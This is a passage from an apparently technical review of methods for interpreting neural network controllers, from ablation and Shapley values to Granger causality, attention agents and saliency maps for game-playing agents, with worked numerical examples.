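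The inputs also come in pairs, since each of the six codes appears once for each frame. Most of the screen changes little between frames, so the two copies will often be nearly equal, like the matching light sensors. Removing both copies would test whether the player needs the code at all, while removing one would show how much it depends on the change between frames.

Watching the network without damaging it can miss the link from input −4 altogether. In an analysis that didn't make it into the published study, the researchers tried transfer entropy, which measures how much one signal helps to predict another:

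transfer entropy = uncertainty about Y's next value, given Y's past − uncertainty given the past of both X and Y

Whenever node 0 stayed suppressed, this method detected no information flowing into it, even in the intact network, where inputs −1 and −4 both link to it. A node that hardly changes is easy to predict from its own past, so no other signal can improve the prediction. The result is reasonable as a description of normal play, but it does not show what input −4 will do once the suppression is removed. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, make the broader point that a unit's activity can be a poor guide to its contribution, because the outcome also depends on what later parts of the network do with its signal.

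These results all come from one network, the highest scorer from 32 runs, and it plays badly. We can't tell from one network how often evolution produces a push and a brake. Repeating the analysis on the best network from each of the other 31 runs could give a first estimate.

Related effects occur in networks trained by gradient descent. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments on attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Some heads suppress others, which can make the suppressed heads look redundant. In one case, removing a suppressing head raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on selected inputs, whereas removing the suppressing link in the Space Invaders player was disastrous. Both cases show that a part's apparent importance can depend on whether another part is suppressing it.

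### The same method on larger networks

Dixit and colleagues later applied the sampled method to much larger networks and released it as software. They began with small networks that classify handwritten digits, and compared each hidden neuron's Shapley value with the average size of its weights. In networks with about 50 hidden neurons, just enough for the task, the two were almost uncorrelated. The correlation was much higher when training penalised large weights. This gives some support to reading the weights of controllers like the drone swarm's, whose fitness score included such a penalty, but much less for an ordinary NEAT network.

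The penalty also made the networks rely on fewer neurons. In networks with 200 hidden neurons, removing the 40 with the highest values reduced accuracy to chance if training had included the penalty, but only to 50% if it hadn't. A controller evolved with a penalty on its weights may therefore be easier to read but more fragile, although nobody here tested this on evolved networks.

Their largest example was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 "experts", blocks of the network that a routing system switches on as needed. They sampled 1,000 orders, which took just under nine days on one graphics processor. Removing one expert cut accuracy by 16% across a set of arithmetic, language and factual tasks, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made no significant difference.

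On a separate set of school mathematics problems, the intact model got about 65% right. Removing the expert with the lowest value for arithmetic slightly improved accuracy, but removing the lowest five reduced it by an average of 4%. Removing the lowest 70 reduced it by 14%, and removing the 40 with the highest values brought it to zero. The values were therefore a good guide to which experts mattered most, but removing several low-value experts together could still lower accuracy.

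Dixit and colleagues point out that the method measures what a unit contributes, not how. In the Space Invaders network, identifying the push and the brake required recordings of four neurons in addition to the Shapley values. Dixit and colleagues also left interactions between units for later work. The values of individual experts in Mixtral don't show which of the 32,640 possible pairs interact.

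## Agents that move in order to see

The Space Invaders player receives the whole screen wherever it moves its cannon. A robot with a camera, like those in Díez and Aznar's swarm, receives only what lies in front of it, so each action partly determines the next input. The network's weights therefore explain only part of the robot's behaviour.

Suppose a robot has a light at an angle x to one side, and its network consists of a single weight, which gives the motor command −0.5x. If the body turns by g for each unit of command, then

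new angle = x − 0.5gx = (1 − 0.5g) × old angle

With g = 1, the angle halves at every step and the robot soon faces the light. With g = 5, the factor is −1.5, so the robot swings past the light and misses by more each time. If someone connects the motors the wrong way round, g is −1, the factor is 1.5 and the robot turns away. The weight is the same in all three cases. Path sums and gradients measure effects only up to the motor command, so they can't show whether the robot finds the light.

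### Networks that steer their own retina

In 2004, Dario Floreano and three colleagues described evolved networks that control an agent and its gaze, an approach known as active vision. Each network receives one brightness value for each patch in a grid covering a small window of the image, called the retina. Some outputs drive the agent, while others move the retina, change its zoom in two of the three tasks, and set whether each patch's value is its average brightness or the brightness of a single pixel.

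| Task | Inputs | Outputs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell triangles from squares | 9 patches, 1 signal that the retina has hit the image border | 2 answers, 4 for the retina | 96 |
| Drive a simulated car | 25 patches, 2 for the retina's position | Steering, acceleration, 4 for the retina | 198 |
| Steer a real robot | 25 patches, 2 for the camera's angles | 2 wheels, 3 for the camera | 160 |

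The network has no hidden nodes. Every input feeds every output, and every output feeds all the outputs at the next step, which gives (10 + 6) × 6 = 96 weights in the shape task.

In the shape task, a triangle or square of random size appeared at a random place. The triangles were twice as wide as they were high, so they had the same area as squares of equal height, and the network could not tell the two shapes apart by the total darkness of the image. The network gave an answer at each of 50 steps and was scored on the share it got right. By the last step, the best networks identified every shape correctly.

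These networks start with a fixed answer and move the retina to the shape, then slide it along one side. They output "square" if the edge is upright and "triangle" if it slants. Some use the corners instead. Nine patches are enough because the retina's movement has already compensated for the shape's position.

For comparison, Floreano's group used gradient descent to train stationary networks with 192 patches covering the whole image. These networks, with up to 15 hidden nodes, never performed above chance. This is weak evidence that the task requires movement, because the training method changed too, and the researchers acknowledge that other architectures might succeed. A closer control would be to evolve the same nine-patch network while moving its retina along paths recorded from another network.

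To find out which features the networks used, the researchers plotted the retina's path, looked at the patches at key moments and compared repeated runs. The architecture also narrows the possibilities, because without hidden nodes each output depends on a single weighted sum of the patches and the previous outputs. It can respond to a simple feature, such as an edge at a certain place on the retina. But the researchers inferred the features from normal behaviour, without disabling any inputs.

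### Two ways to follow a road

The evolved cars drove three alpine circuits as well as trained human drivers or better, using one of two strategies. Some cars zoomed in on the far edge of the road and kept the retina on it. As the car approached that edge, the retina moved down the windscreen, and the inputs for the retina's position made the car steer away. Other cars kept the retina zoomed out on one side of the view and steered by where the road edge fell on the patches.

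Correlating the inputs with the steering could hide how much the tracking cars rely on the patches. Let e be the height of the road edge in the windscreen and r the height of the retina. The patches depend on e − r, while the steering depends mainly on r. With perfect tracking, e − r is always zero, so the patches never change and only the position inputs would appear to matter. Blanking the patches would still make the retina lose the road. In a car with a fixed gaze, disabling the position inputs should do little harm.

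The robot drove around a walled arena two metres square. Its camera could see the rest of the office, where people came and went, but the evolved networks pointed it down at the line between the dark floor and the white walls. The more white there was in the top half of the view, the more the right wheel slowed, which turned the robot away from the wall.

The robot thus avoided distraction from visitors by keeping them out of view. Its weights don't need to filter out people, because the patches never show any in normal driving. If someone tilted the camera up, the same weights might steer the robot badly.

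Some networks kept the camera moving. Others turned it down and to the left at the start and held it there, while the robot's own motion kept the edge in view. Both groups scored equally well. Disabling the camera motors after the first few seconds would probably harm only the first group.

### An agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds

Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, gives a much fuller analysis of one such loop. The agent moves left and right along the ground while an object falls towards it. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven rays fan upwards over 30 degrees, and each gives a stronger signal the closer the object it hits. Seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which feed each other and two motor neurons. Each neuron follows

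τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(sⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

where sᵢ is the neuron's state, θⱼ is the bias of neuron j, and Iᵢ is the ray's signal (zero for the other neurons). The sensory neurons also have a gain, left out here. The time constant τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron responds, so its state lags behind the input.

The agent averaged 97% over 10,000 random trials. It first moves under the object, then sweeps from side to side. The sweeps shrink until the agent stops if the object is a circle, but the agent moves away if it is a diamond.

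The circle fits exactly inside the diamond, so the two differ only in the diamond's corners. Beer added the corners to the circle in every combination. With either side corner present, the agent avoided the object, while the bottom corner alone made little difference. The agent was therefore responding mainly to width. Further tests with ellipses, wedges and other shapes put the boundary at a width of about 33 units; the circle is 30 units wide and the diamond 42. These experiments change the objects and leave the network and the sensorimotor loop intact, so they don't produce impossible sensor readings.

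The agent often caught objects about 40 units wide, although it avoided slightly narrower and slightly wider ones. To explain this anomaly, Beer calculated how fast the agent would eventually move if the object stayed fixed at each point in its field of view. The resulting map has regions where the agent moves towards the object, regions where it moves away, and a central region where it stops.

The wiring explains the central region. When an object covers the middle five rays, inhibition of the interneurons outweighs excitation. If the rays are 5 degrees apart, a centred object of width w covers those five once its height falls below

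(w/2) / tan 10° = 2.8w

That is about 85 units for an object as wide as the circle and 120 for the full diamond. Objects fall 3 units per time step, so the diamond reaches this point about 12 steps earlier, when the agent is at a different stage of its sweep.

A circle usually enters the central region as it crosses the middle of the agent's view for the fourth time, and the agent stops. An object 40 units wide can get trapped there on its third crossing. The full diamond does not get trapped on either crossing because the larger avoidance regions drive the agent away. Beer predicted that the agent would also catch objects in two other width ranges, one on the second crossing and one on the first. Tests with much wider diamonds confirmed both ranges, which start at widths of about 48 and 59.

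The agent's behavior depends on its neurons' lag as well as on the map and the ray readings. As with the grid-world foragers, the effect of a reading depends on the agent's internal state, so the agent may stop under one circle and sweep past another in the central region if its neurons were in different states when the circles arrived. When Beer made the interneurons respond faster, performance dropped sharply.

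Beer also swapped the circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at different moments during the fall. As the swap was made later, the outcome switched back and forth until late in the trial, so the agent did not decide at any single moment.

The most specific test involved interneuron 9, which drives the sweeps in one direction. On the last sweep under a circle, interneuron 12 becomes active and inhibits interneuron 9 until it shuts down. Beer predicted that cutting the link from 12 to 9 just as the circle entered the central region would let the sweep continue. Cutting it at that point made the agent avoid the circles. The wiring diagram shows that the link is inhibitory, but Beer had to study the whole system in motion to find out when the link mattered.

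This agent uses internal state, but a network without any can also cope when identical readings call for different responses. *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity* compared agents with and without memory in a task that required moving to categorise objects, and both kinds coped with this ambiguity. An agent without memory always responds to the same reading in the same way, so it has to move to where the readings differ.

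### Granger causality and transfer entropy

All of Beer's tests intervene in the system. Two common measures try to find influences from recordings alone. Granger causality measures how much the past of one signal, X, improves predictions of another, Y:

G(X→Y) = ln(V₁ / V₂)

V₁ is the error variance of a linear model that predicts Y from Y's past, and V₂ is the error variance when the model also uses X's past. *Granger Causality Analysis in Neuroscience and Neuroimaging* (Seth, Barrett and Barnett, 2015) describes Granger causality as a statistical, predictive notion of causality.

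Transfer entropy, which missed the silenced link in the Space Invaders player, does the same job without assuming a linear relationship:

T(X→Y) = Σ p(y′, y, x) log₂ [ p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y) ]

Here y′ is the next value of Y, y and x are the past values of the two signals, and the sum runs over all combinations of these values. The result is in bits. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) showed that the two measures are equivalent for Gaussian (bell-curve) variables. T is then half of G, apart from a change of units.

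Both measures depend on how the agent behaves as well as on its weights. Suppose each action is 0.8 times the last sensor reading plus noise with variance 0.36, and the readings are independent with variance 1. The error in predicting the action has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 without the readings and 0.36 with them, so G = ln(1/0.36) = 1.02. If the agent keeps its gaze so steady that the variance of the readings falls to 0.01, G falls by a factor of nearly 60, to ln(0.3664/0.36) = 0.018, even though the weight is still 0.8.

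When tracking is perfect, the reading is constant and both measures are exactly zero. The same would be true for the patches of the car that follows the road edge.

### When the action produces the input

The opposite error is to find an influence where there is none, most simply by mistaking a correlation for one. If a robot has a window on its right, turning right raises its light sensor's reading, so the reading correlates with right turns even if the network doesn't use the sensor.

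Using only the past doesn't fully solve this. Suppose an internal neuron takes the value 0 or 1 at random at each step. Its value moves the eye, which sets the sensor reading one step later, and sets the wheels' direction two steps later. The sensor has no link to the wheels, yet its last reading predicts their next movement perfectly, while their own past predicts nothing. The transfer entropy from sensor to wheels is therefore 1 bit, the highest possible for a signal with two values.

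If we also include the internal neuron's past, the transfer entropy correctly falls to zero. In an evolved network we can record every neuron, which is a big advantage over recording from brains. But as we include more neurons, the calculation soon needs a great deal of data. Even if Beer's 14 neurons could only be on or off, they would have 16,384 possible combined states.

*State Transitions During Discrimination Learning in the Gerbil Auditory Cortex* also warns that Granger causality works poorly when influences are circular, as they are in any agent whose actions change its inputs.

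### Evolved gaze controllers

In *Environment and behavior influence the complexity of evolved neural networks*, Seth and Edelman (2004) evolved networks that move a simulated head and eye to keep a target in view. Some evolved in simple conditions and others in more complex ones, with differences in both the environment and the body. In *Causal connectivity of evolved neural networks during behavior*, Seth (2005) then used Granger causality to map the influences between neurons in intact networks.

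The networks with richer behaviour had more influences between neurons and a stronger flow from sensory inputs to motor outputs. They also differed in which neurons mainly exerted influence and which mainly received it. The analysis could predict the effects of removing parts of the network, which is its most convincing result because it comes from interventions.

The stronger flow from sensors to motors is harder to interpret. Sensor readings probably vary more in a more varied environment, and this alone can raise G, as the example with weight 0.8 showed. Running every network in both simple and complex conditions would help separate the effect of its evolved weights from that of its surroundings.

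*Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* describes three model neurons that inhibit one another in a ring. Granger causality recovered the correct wiring when noise made the neurons fire irregularly. But Srinivasan and Stevens (2011), in *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, report that in the same research, the mechanisms that keep a circuit working when its properties change made the method fail. Evolved controllers may well cause similar problems because they often have redundant parts.

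### A brain scan for fighting creatures

Another approach is to present a stimulus and see which neurons respond. Godin-Dubois, Cussat-Blanc and Duthen (2022), in *Explaining the Neuroevolution of Fighting Creatures Through Virtual fMRI*, did this with simulated creatures that fight using horns and arms. Virtual fMRI is named after functional magnetic resonance imaging, which maps activity in living brains. The creatures' bodies and networks evolved together for 2,000 generations, singly or in teams of two. This produced 192 champions with up to 340 hidden neurons.

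For the scan, the researchers pinned a creature to the centre of an empty arena and swung it from side to side, so that even eyes on the sides of its head would see what was in front. Three times, they presented a stimulus for four seconds and then removed it for four seconds. For each neuron, they used a statistical test to compare the 300 time steps with the stimulus to the 300 without. They then grouped neurons that responded to the same stimuli into modules.

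| Stimulus | Champions with responding neurons, across the types of evolution tested |
|---|---|
| Touch on the main body | 29–46% |
| Sudden loss of health | 21–38% |
| Pain signal alone | 15–27% |
| Familiar opponent in view | 52–60% |
| Ally in view | 52–56% |
| Noise of another creature moving | 23–35% |

Pinning the creature in place removes the confound, because its movements can no longer produce the stimulus. But the scan only shows which neurons can respond, not which inputs the creature relies on. One champion had modules for touch, pain and health, but those inputs were idle in its own fights because nothing ever hit its main body.

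The test also doesn't fully support the modules' names. The opponent test compares a visible opponent with an empty arena, so a neuron that responds to any nearby object counts as an opponent neuron. If such a neuron narrowly passes the opponent test and narrowly fails the ally test, it appears to tell the two apart. Alternating directly between ally and opponent would be a better test.

The number of observations is also misleading, because consecutive time steps are not independent. There are only three periods with the stimulus and three without. If a neuron is more active in all three stimulus periods than in the other three, a random ordering of the six would produce the same result one time in 20. That is far too weak as evidence in a network with hundreds of neurons. More repeats at irregular intervals would strengthen the evidence and help rule out slow drifts and internal rhythms.

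Godin-Dubois and colleagues also ran a test with the loop between action and sensing intact. They took two teammates that exchanged calls during a fight and muted one at a time. When they muted the first, its partner called differently, and the muted creature lost its target and drifted away. Creatures can't hear their own calls in this simulation, so muting the first creature changed its inputs only through what others did in response. When they muted the second, the first called repeatedly, but the two still attacked the same opponent.

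This suggests that the calls help with coordination, but a small change early in a fight can alter the rest of it. Repeating the test from many starting positions, and comparing muting with equally small random disturbances, would show whether losing the calls caused the difference.

### Replaying the inputs, and what that destroys

A more general way to remove the confound is to record all the inputs during a normal run and feed them back to the network, regardless of what it does. If the network starts in the same state and has no internal randomness, it repeats its original actions exactly. We can then change only one sensor's recording. Any change in the actions must be the network's response to that sensor. In the example with the random internal neuron, changing the recorded reading would leave the wheels unaffected, as it should.

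Replay can't measure performance, because it also removes the agent's ability to correct its mistakes. Take the light-seeking robot with g = 1, and suppose a slight slope turns it by an extra 0.1 degrees per step. With the loop intact, the angle settles at 0.2 degrees, where the correction of 0.5 × 0.2 cancels the slope. If we replay readings from level ground, where the robot faced the light throughout, it never corrects anything and is off by 10 degrees after 100 steps, even though the network is unchanged and the readings are ones it normally receives.

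Breaking even part of the loop can reverse the result. Beer stopped the object's fall but left the agent free to move. With the object held 75 units above it, the agent moved under circles and away from diamonds, as it should. At 50 units it did the opposite. This doesn't matter in normal trials, because by the time the object is that close, the agent is already under the circle or well away from the diamond. Someone who tested the agent only at 50 units would conclude that it catches diamonds.

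Replay is therefore useful for studying what the network does with a sensor reading, while intact runs are useful for testing whether performance depends on it. The 2026 study of a fly-inspired walking controller avoids some of the damage by substituting inputs only at saved moments, before errors can build up.

Another option is to leave the loop intact and add small random changes to one sensor. Because the agent didn't produce these changes, any consistent relationship between them and its next action reflects the sensor's effect. If we add or subtract 0.1 at random, the estimate is

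effect per unit = (average action after +0.1 − average action after −0.1) / 0.2

This would show that the tracking car's patches move its retina, even though they hardly vary in normal driving. It wouldn't show how the car responds to a large change, such as losing sight of the road.

Beer's analysis recovers some of what is lost by cutting the loop. Beer made the map of eventual speeds by holding the object still, then added back the object's fall, the agent's movement and the neurons' lag, and used the combination to predict catches at object widths the agent had never met.

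## Agents that play from pixels, with attention and saliency maps

A 96 × 96-pixel colour image gives a controller 27,648 inputs, and connecting each of them to just 16 hidden nodes requires more than 440,000 weights. Reading those weights or ablating pixels one at a time reveals little, because neighbouring pixels usually have nearly the same value, like the two matching light sensors.

One approach is to build a controller that can use only a small part of the image at a time. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) evolved an "attention agent" that picks ten small patches of each frame and acts only on their positions. Another approach is to leave the network as it is and draw a saliency map, a picture of which parts of the image affect its output.

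### Ten patches out of 529

The attention agent handles each frame in five steps:

1. It shrinks the frame to 96 × 96 pixels and slides a 7 × 7 window across it, four pixels at a time. The window has 23 positions in each direction, which makes 529 overlapping patches. Each patch consists of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 colour values.
2. It turns each patch into two lists of four numbers, a key and a query, using the same weights for every patch.
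3. It compares the key of every patch i with the query of every patch j, which gives the share of i's "vote" that goes to j.
4. It adds up the votes for each patch and keeps the ten patches with the most.
5. It passes the row and column of those ten patches to the controller, in order of rank.

The votes are

voteᵢⱼ = exp(kᵢ · qⱼ / √147) / Σₗ exp(kᵢ · qₗ / √147)

where kᵢ · qⱼ means multiplying the matching numbers in the key and the query and adding up the results. Dividing by the sum makes each patch's votes add up to 1.

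The controller is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network. It has 16 nodes and receives 20 numbers, two for each selected patch. The patches' appearance affects only the ranking and never reaches the controller.

The keys and queries take 592 weights each and the controller 2,483, or 3,667 in total. Gradient training doesn't suit this design, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the list of ten patches unchanged. Tang and colleagues instead used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also learns which weights to change together. It tracks every pair of weights, which is feasible for 3,667 weights but not for millions.

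In the driving task, the agent sees a randomly generated track from above. It averaged 914 points over 100 tests, and 900 counts as solving the task. An earlier evolved driver with about 4.7 million weights had scored 903. In the Doom task, the agent dodges fireballs by moving left or right and gets a point for each step it survives. It averaged 1,125 points, above the required 750.

### What the selection guarantees

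Highlighting the ten patches on the screen shows where the controller's 20 input numbers come from. In the driving task, the patches lie mostly along the edge of the road and shift to the turns before the car changes direction. In Doom, they include fireballs, monsters and nearby walls.

If a change to the image leaves the ten patches and their order the same, the action stays exactly the same too, as long as the LSTM's memory is the same. The other 519 patches can therefore matter only through the ranking. But they can matter that way even if they never make the list themselves, because they also vote. Suppose there are three patches and the agent keeps only the top one:

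| Votes from | For A | For B | For C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Patch A ranks first. If C's colours change so that it gives 0.2 to A and 0.7 to B, the totals become 1.0 and 1.7, and B ranks first. C ranks last both times, but its content determines which patch's position the controller receives. Tang and colleagues describe the agent as temporarily blind to discarded patches, but this is true only of the controller.

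The design doesn't guarantee that the controller uses a selected patch. In Doom, the agent often selects the player's portrait in the panel at the bottom of the screen, and Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses it as an anchor for estimating the distance to fireballs. But the portrait's coordinates are the same in every frame, so a bias could serve the same purpose. The portrait may only be filling a place in the list when there are few fireballs.

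The fireballs may not matter much either. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, Pinto and Tavares (2025) evolved a smaller agent that groups similar pixels into regions and passes the position of one region to its controller. In Doom, it selects the rightmost monster, ignores the fireballs and moves rhythmically from side to side. This works because the monsters aim at the player's current position. The smaller agent averaged 931, against 959 for the attention agent evolved with the same reduced budget, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pinto and Tavares suggest that the attention agent's controller might also ignore the fireball positions it receives.

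Equal scores are weak evidence for that, since two players can do equally well in different ways. A version of their agent that passes ten regions to its controller scored 1,193 and seemed to react more to fireballs, but it also differed in other ways. Feeding the attention agent's controller fireball positions from another game would test the suggestion directly.

The evidence is firmer for the one-region agent on the driving task. Its controller receives only two numbers, which give the position of one region of the image. That region is usually the smaller area of grass, which tends to lie in the direction of the next turn. The tracks are random, so a controller that ignored both numbers would steer the same way on every track and soon drive off. The agent's average score of 910 therefore shows that it relies on that position. The same argument doesn't apply to Doom, where an agent may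 survive for a long time by moving back and forth and ignoring its input.

### Changing the track and the room

Tang and colleagues also tested their finished agents in altered versions of both tasks, without further training. For comparison, they tested a "world model" agent, whose controller works from a compressed code for the whole image, much as the Space Invaders player's does.

| Task | Change | Attention agent | World model agent |
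|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | None | 914 | 901 |
| Driving | Random shift in the colours of road and grass | 866 | 655 |
| Driving | Black bars at both sides of the screen | 900 | 166 |
| Driving | Red blob near the car | 898 | 446 |
| Doom | None | 1,125 | 959 |
| Doom | Higher walls | 934 | 243 |
| Doom | Different floor texture | 1,120 | 218 |
| Doom | Text floating at the top | 1,035 | 240 |

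The attention agent evidently depends much less on these details. Its small losses in the driving task are probably real, because each is about three or more standard errors over 100 test drives. In Doom, the loss with higher walls is probably real too, but the other two could be due to chance. Driving scores also varied much more between drives when the colours were shifted, which suggests that the agent drove well with most colours and failed with a few.

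Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose changes that suit attention-based agents and left the important objects alone. These tests therefore mainly show what the agent can do without. The changes that made it fail are more informative about what it needs. When the team added a second lane beside the real one, the selected patches moved to the new lane, and the car crossed over and drove on it. So the agent follows something that looks like a lane rather than the particular lane it started on. When the team replaced the grass with online videos, the car stopped with the selected patches on a cat with a white belly.

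Replacing the grass with random noise lowered the score to −58. Tang and colleagues then evolved new agents from scratch in the noisy version, and these selected only patches of noise and never the road. They still averaged 577 points. Each step subtracts 0.1 points and a complete track earns 1,000, so a score of 577 over a full drive of 1,000 steps means covering about two thirds of the track. Anyone looking at the highlighted patches, though, would probably conclude that the noise was distracting the agents.

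This is probably because patches of noise show where the road isn't. More patches would mark out the road better, which is consistent with the score rising from 452 with five patches to 660 with twenty. The highlighting correctly showed which patches the controller received, but not how it used them.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map needs no special architecture. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small area of the current frame and measure how far the network's outputs move:

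S = ½ Σₐ (uₐ − uₐ′)²

Here uₐ is the network's score for action a on the intact frame, and uₐ′ is its score on the blurred one. The calculation is repeated at every fifth pixel in each direction, and the frame is coloured by the size of S. Blur serves as the replacement value because it removes detail without adding the sharp new edges that a grey square would.

Blurring an area that is already uniform changes nothing, so S is always zero there. An empty stretch of floor gets no colour on the map, even if the player is moving there because it's empty.

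A high S also doesn't necessarily mean a change in behaviour. Suppose the network scores "left" at 2 and "right" at 0, which softmax turns into an 88% chance of moving left. If blurring the ball changes both scores to 1, S is 1 and the chance falls to 50%. If blurring the scoreboard changes the scores to 3 and 1, S is also 1, but the chance of moving left is still 88%.

A gradient-based saliency map of the attention agent would be blank on almost every frame, because a tiny change to a pixel doesn't change the list of patches. Blurring a whole fireball could push its patches off the list, and a saliency map made by blurring would show that effect.

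Greydanus and colleagues checked their method on a case with a known answer. They trained networks to copy an expert player and coded the expert's move in a few pixels at the top of the frame. For a control group of networks, those pixels were random. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but their saliency maps clearly differed. The maps also helped 31 students judge which of two players had the more robust strategy. With the maps, the share who correctly picked the control player rose from 36% to 58%.

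Most saliency maps can't be checked against a known answer. In Pong, the map for one strong player highlighted its own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the approaching ball. Greydanus and colleagues took this as evidence that the player had learned a fixed routine against a predictable opponent. But they blurred only the current frame, and the network is recurrent, so its state may have carried information about the ball's path from earlier frames. Blurring the ball in a single frame could then have little effect even if the player relied heavily on it. Hiding the ball for half a second would help distinguish the two explanations.

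### Evolved players in the Atari Model Zoo

Greydanus and colleagues trained all their players by gradient descent. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Atari Model Zoo, a public collection of trained networks that includes evolved players. The collection covers 55 games and seven training methods, including a genetic algorithm and an evolution strategy. But the paper mentions perturbation maps only as a possible addition, and Uber invited others to contribute saliency maps in *Creating a Zoo of Atari-Playing Agents* (2019), an account of the same project.

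Each network receives the last four frames. In the gradient-trained players, the weights that connect directly to the image often formed regular patterns, some of them like edge detectors, and were stronger for the current frame than for older ones. In the evolved players, these weights were less regular and were no stronger for one frame than for another.

This doesn't show that evolved players rely more on the past. The four frames are identical wherever nothing on the screen moves, so selection doesn't favour any one of them there. Random weights don't favour a particular frame either, so evolution may have changed this layer very little. Replacing the three older frames with copies of the current one would show how much each player depends on them.

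In the submarine game Seaquest, Such and colleagues found a neuron that responded to the player's own submarine in one gradient-trained player, but found no such neuron in the evolved players. The evolved players had settled on sinking to the seabed and staying there until the oxygen ran out, which hardly requires tracking the submarine. The difference may therefore come from the strategy rather than from evolution itself. Players trained with A2C, a gradient method, settled on the same strategy, so it would be fairer to compare the evolved players with them.

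A player's strategy also makes noise tests harder to interpret. When Such and colleagues added noise to the images, the evolved players and others trained to choose actions directly tended to lose a smaller share of their scores than players trained to predict future points. This doesn't necessarily mean they were more robust, because the players trained to predict points had higher scores to lose, and a player that does the same thing whatever is on the screen loses nothing.

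### Moving the tunnel

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps of game-playing agents. They found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers. Forty of these tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues propose stating each claim so that it could turn out false, then changing the game itself to test the prediction. Blurring pixels can produce an image that the game would never show, so they used versions of Atari games in which they could move a brick or an enemy and let the game draw the screen as usual. They tested three claims about players trained with A2C this way.

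In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and the saliency map then highlights the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested whether this means the agents aim at tunnels, in which case the map should also highlight a tunnel in a different place. When they shifted or mirrored the bricks, the highlighting didn't follow the tunnel, even when they also moved the ball and paddle.

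This refutes the general claim that the player looks for tunnels wherever they are. It doesn't show that the player ignores the tunnel in its usual place, where it had far more practice. The test also compares one saliency map with another, whereas filling in the original tunnel and recording where the player then sends the ball would test its aim directly.

The other two claims concerned Amidar, a maze game. Enemies close to the player seemed to have higher saliency, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency. Moving the enemies closer or farther away made almost no difference to their saliency.

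The saliency maps also highlighted the displayed score, often as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected how many points the player earned, typically because it died early, and the resets and random numbers did the most damage. Yet the score's saliency stayed much the same.

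The saliency map correctly showed that the player depends on the displayed score, which is surprising. Amidar always unfolds the same way, so the player may use the score to track how far along its route it is. But the map couldn't show which changes to the score would hurt its play, and a claim about how the player uses the score needs to predict that.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for establishing them. They also warn that repeated changes of this kind work less well on recurrent agents, which can remember earlier changes. The attention agent is recurrent, so each test on it should start from a fresh game.

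### Checking the maps

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, responded by measuring how faithful the maps are. They compared five methods on gradient-trained players of four games. One check randomizes the weights of the network's output layer. Because that layer determines the action, a faithful map should change a great deal, but maps made by Greydanus and colleagues' method changed comparatively little. Basing S on the chosen action alone largely fixed this. The fault is consistent with the scoreboard example, where S counted a rise in every action's score as a change in the choice of action.

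Another check starts with the whole frame hidden and uncovers the most salient pixels first. If the map is right, the network's output should quickly recover. No method did best throughout, and the results depended on how the researchers hid the pixels. Methods that blacked out parts of the frame did well when the check also used black, but poorly when it used random colours. With random colours, randomly generated maps slightly outdid all five methods on one measure in two of the games, until Huber and colleagues changed the colours that two of the methods used. The choice of replacement value therefore matters as much for saliency maps as it did for the ablations of the foraging robot.

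Researchers still use saliency maps despite the criticism. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats them as a main type of explanation and refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), which is about image classifiers, finds that researchers still don't agree on what the maps are for. It distinguishes "Why a husky?" from "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?", and the same distinction applies to actions. In the earlier example, blurring the scoreboard changes the score for "left" but not its lead over "right", so the scoreboard is part of the answer to "Why left?" but not to "Why left and not right?"

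Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accept Atrey and colleagues' criticism and combine the maps with experiments. They add up the saliency of each object over many frames, then alter the objects and measure the score. In Breakout, about 60% of the saliency fell on the bricks for agents trained with DQN or QR-DQN, and about 20% for agents trained with A2C or PPO. Recolouring the bricks ruined the first group's play but barely affected the second group's. Changing a similar number of pixels in the scoreboard and the wall above the bricks harmed neither group.

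Here the maps correctly predicted which players would fail, but the prediction needed checking because a fifth of the second group's saliency also fell on the bricks, and those players did just as well when the bricks changed colour. The first group's failure shows only that those players depend on the bricks having their usual colour. Testing whether they also keep track of which bricks are left would require removing or adding bricks and seeing whether they play differently.
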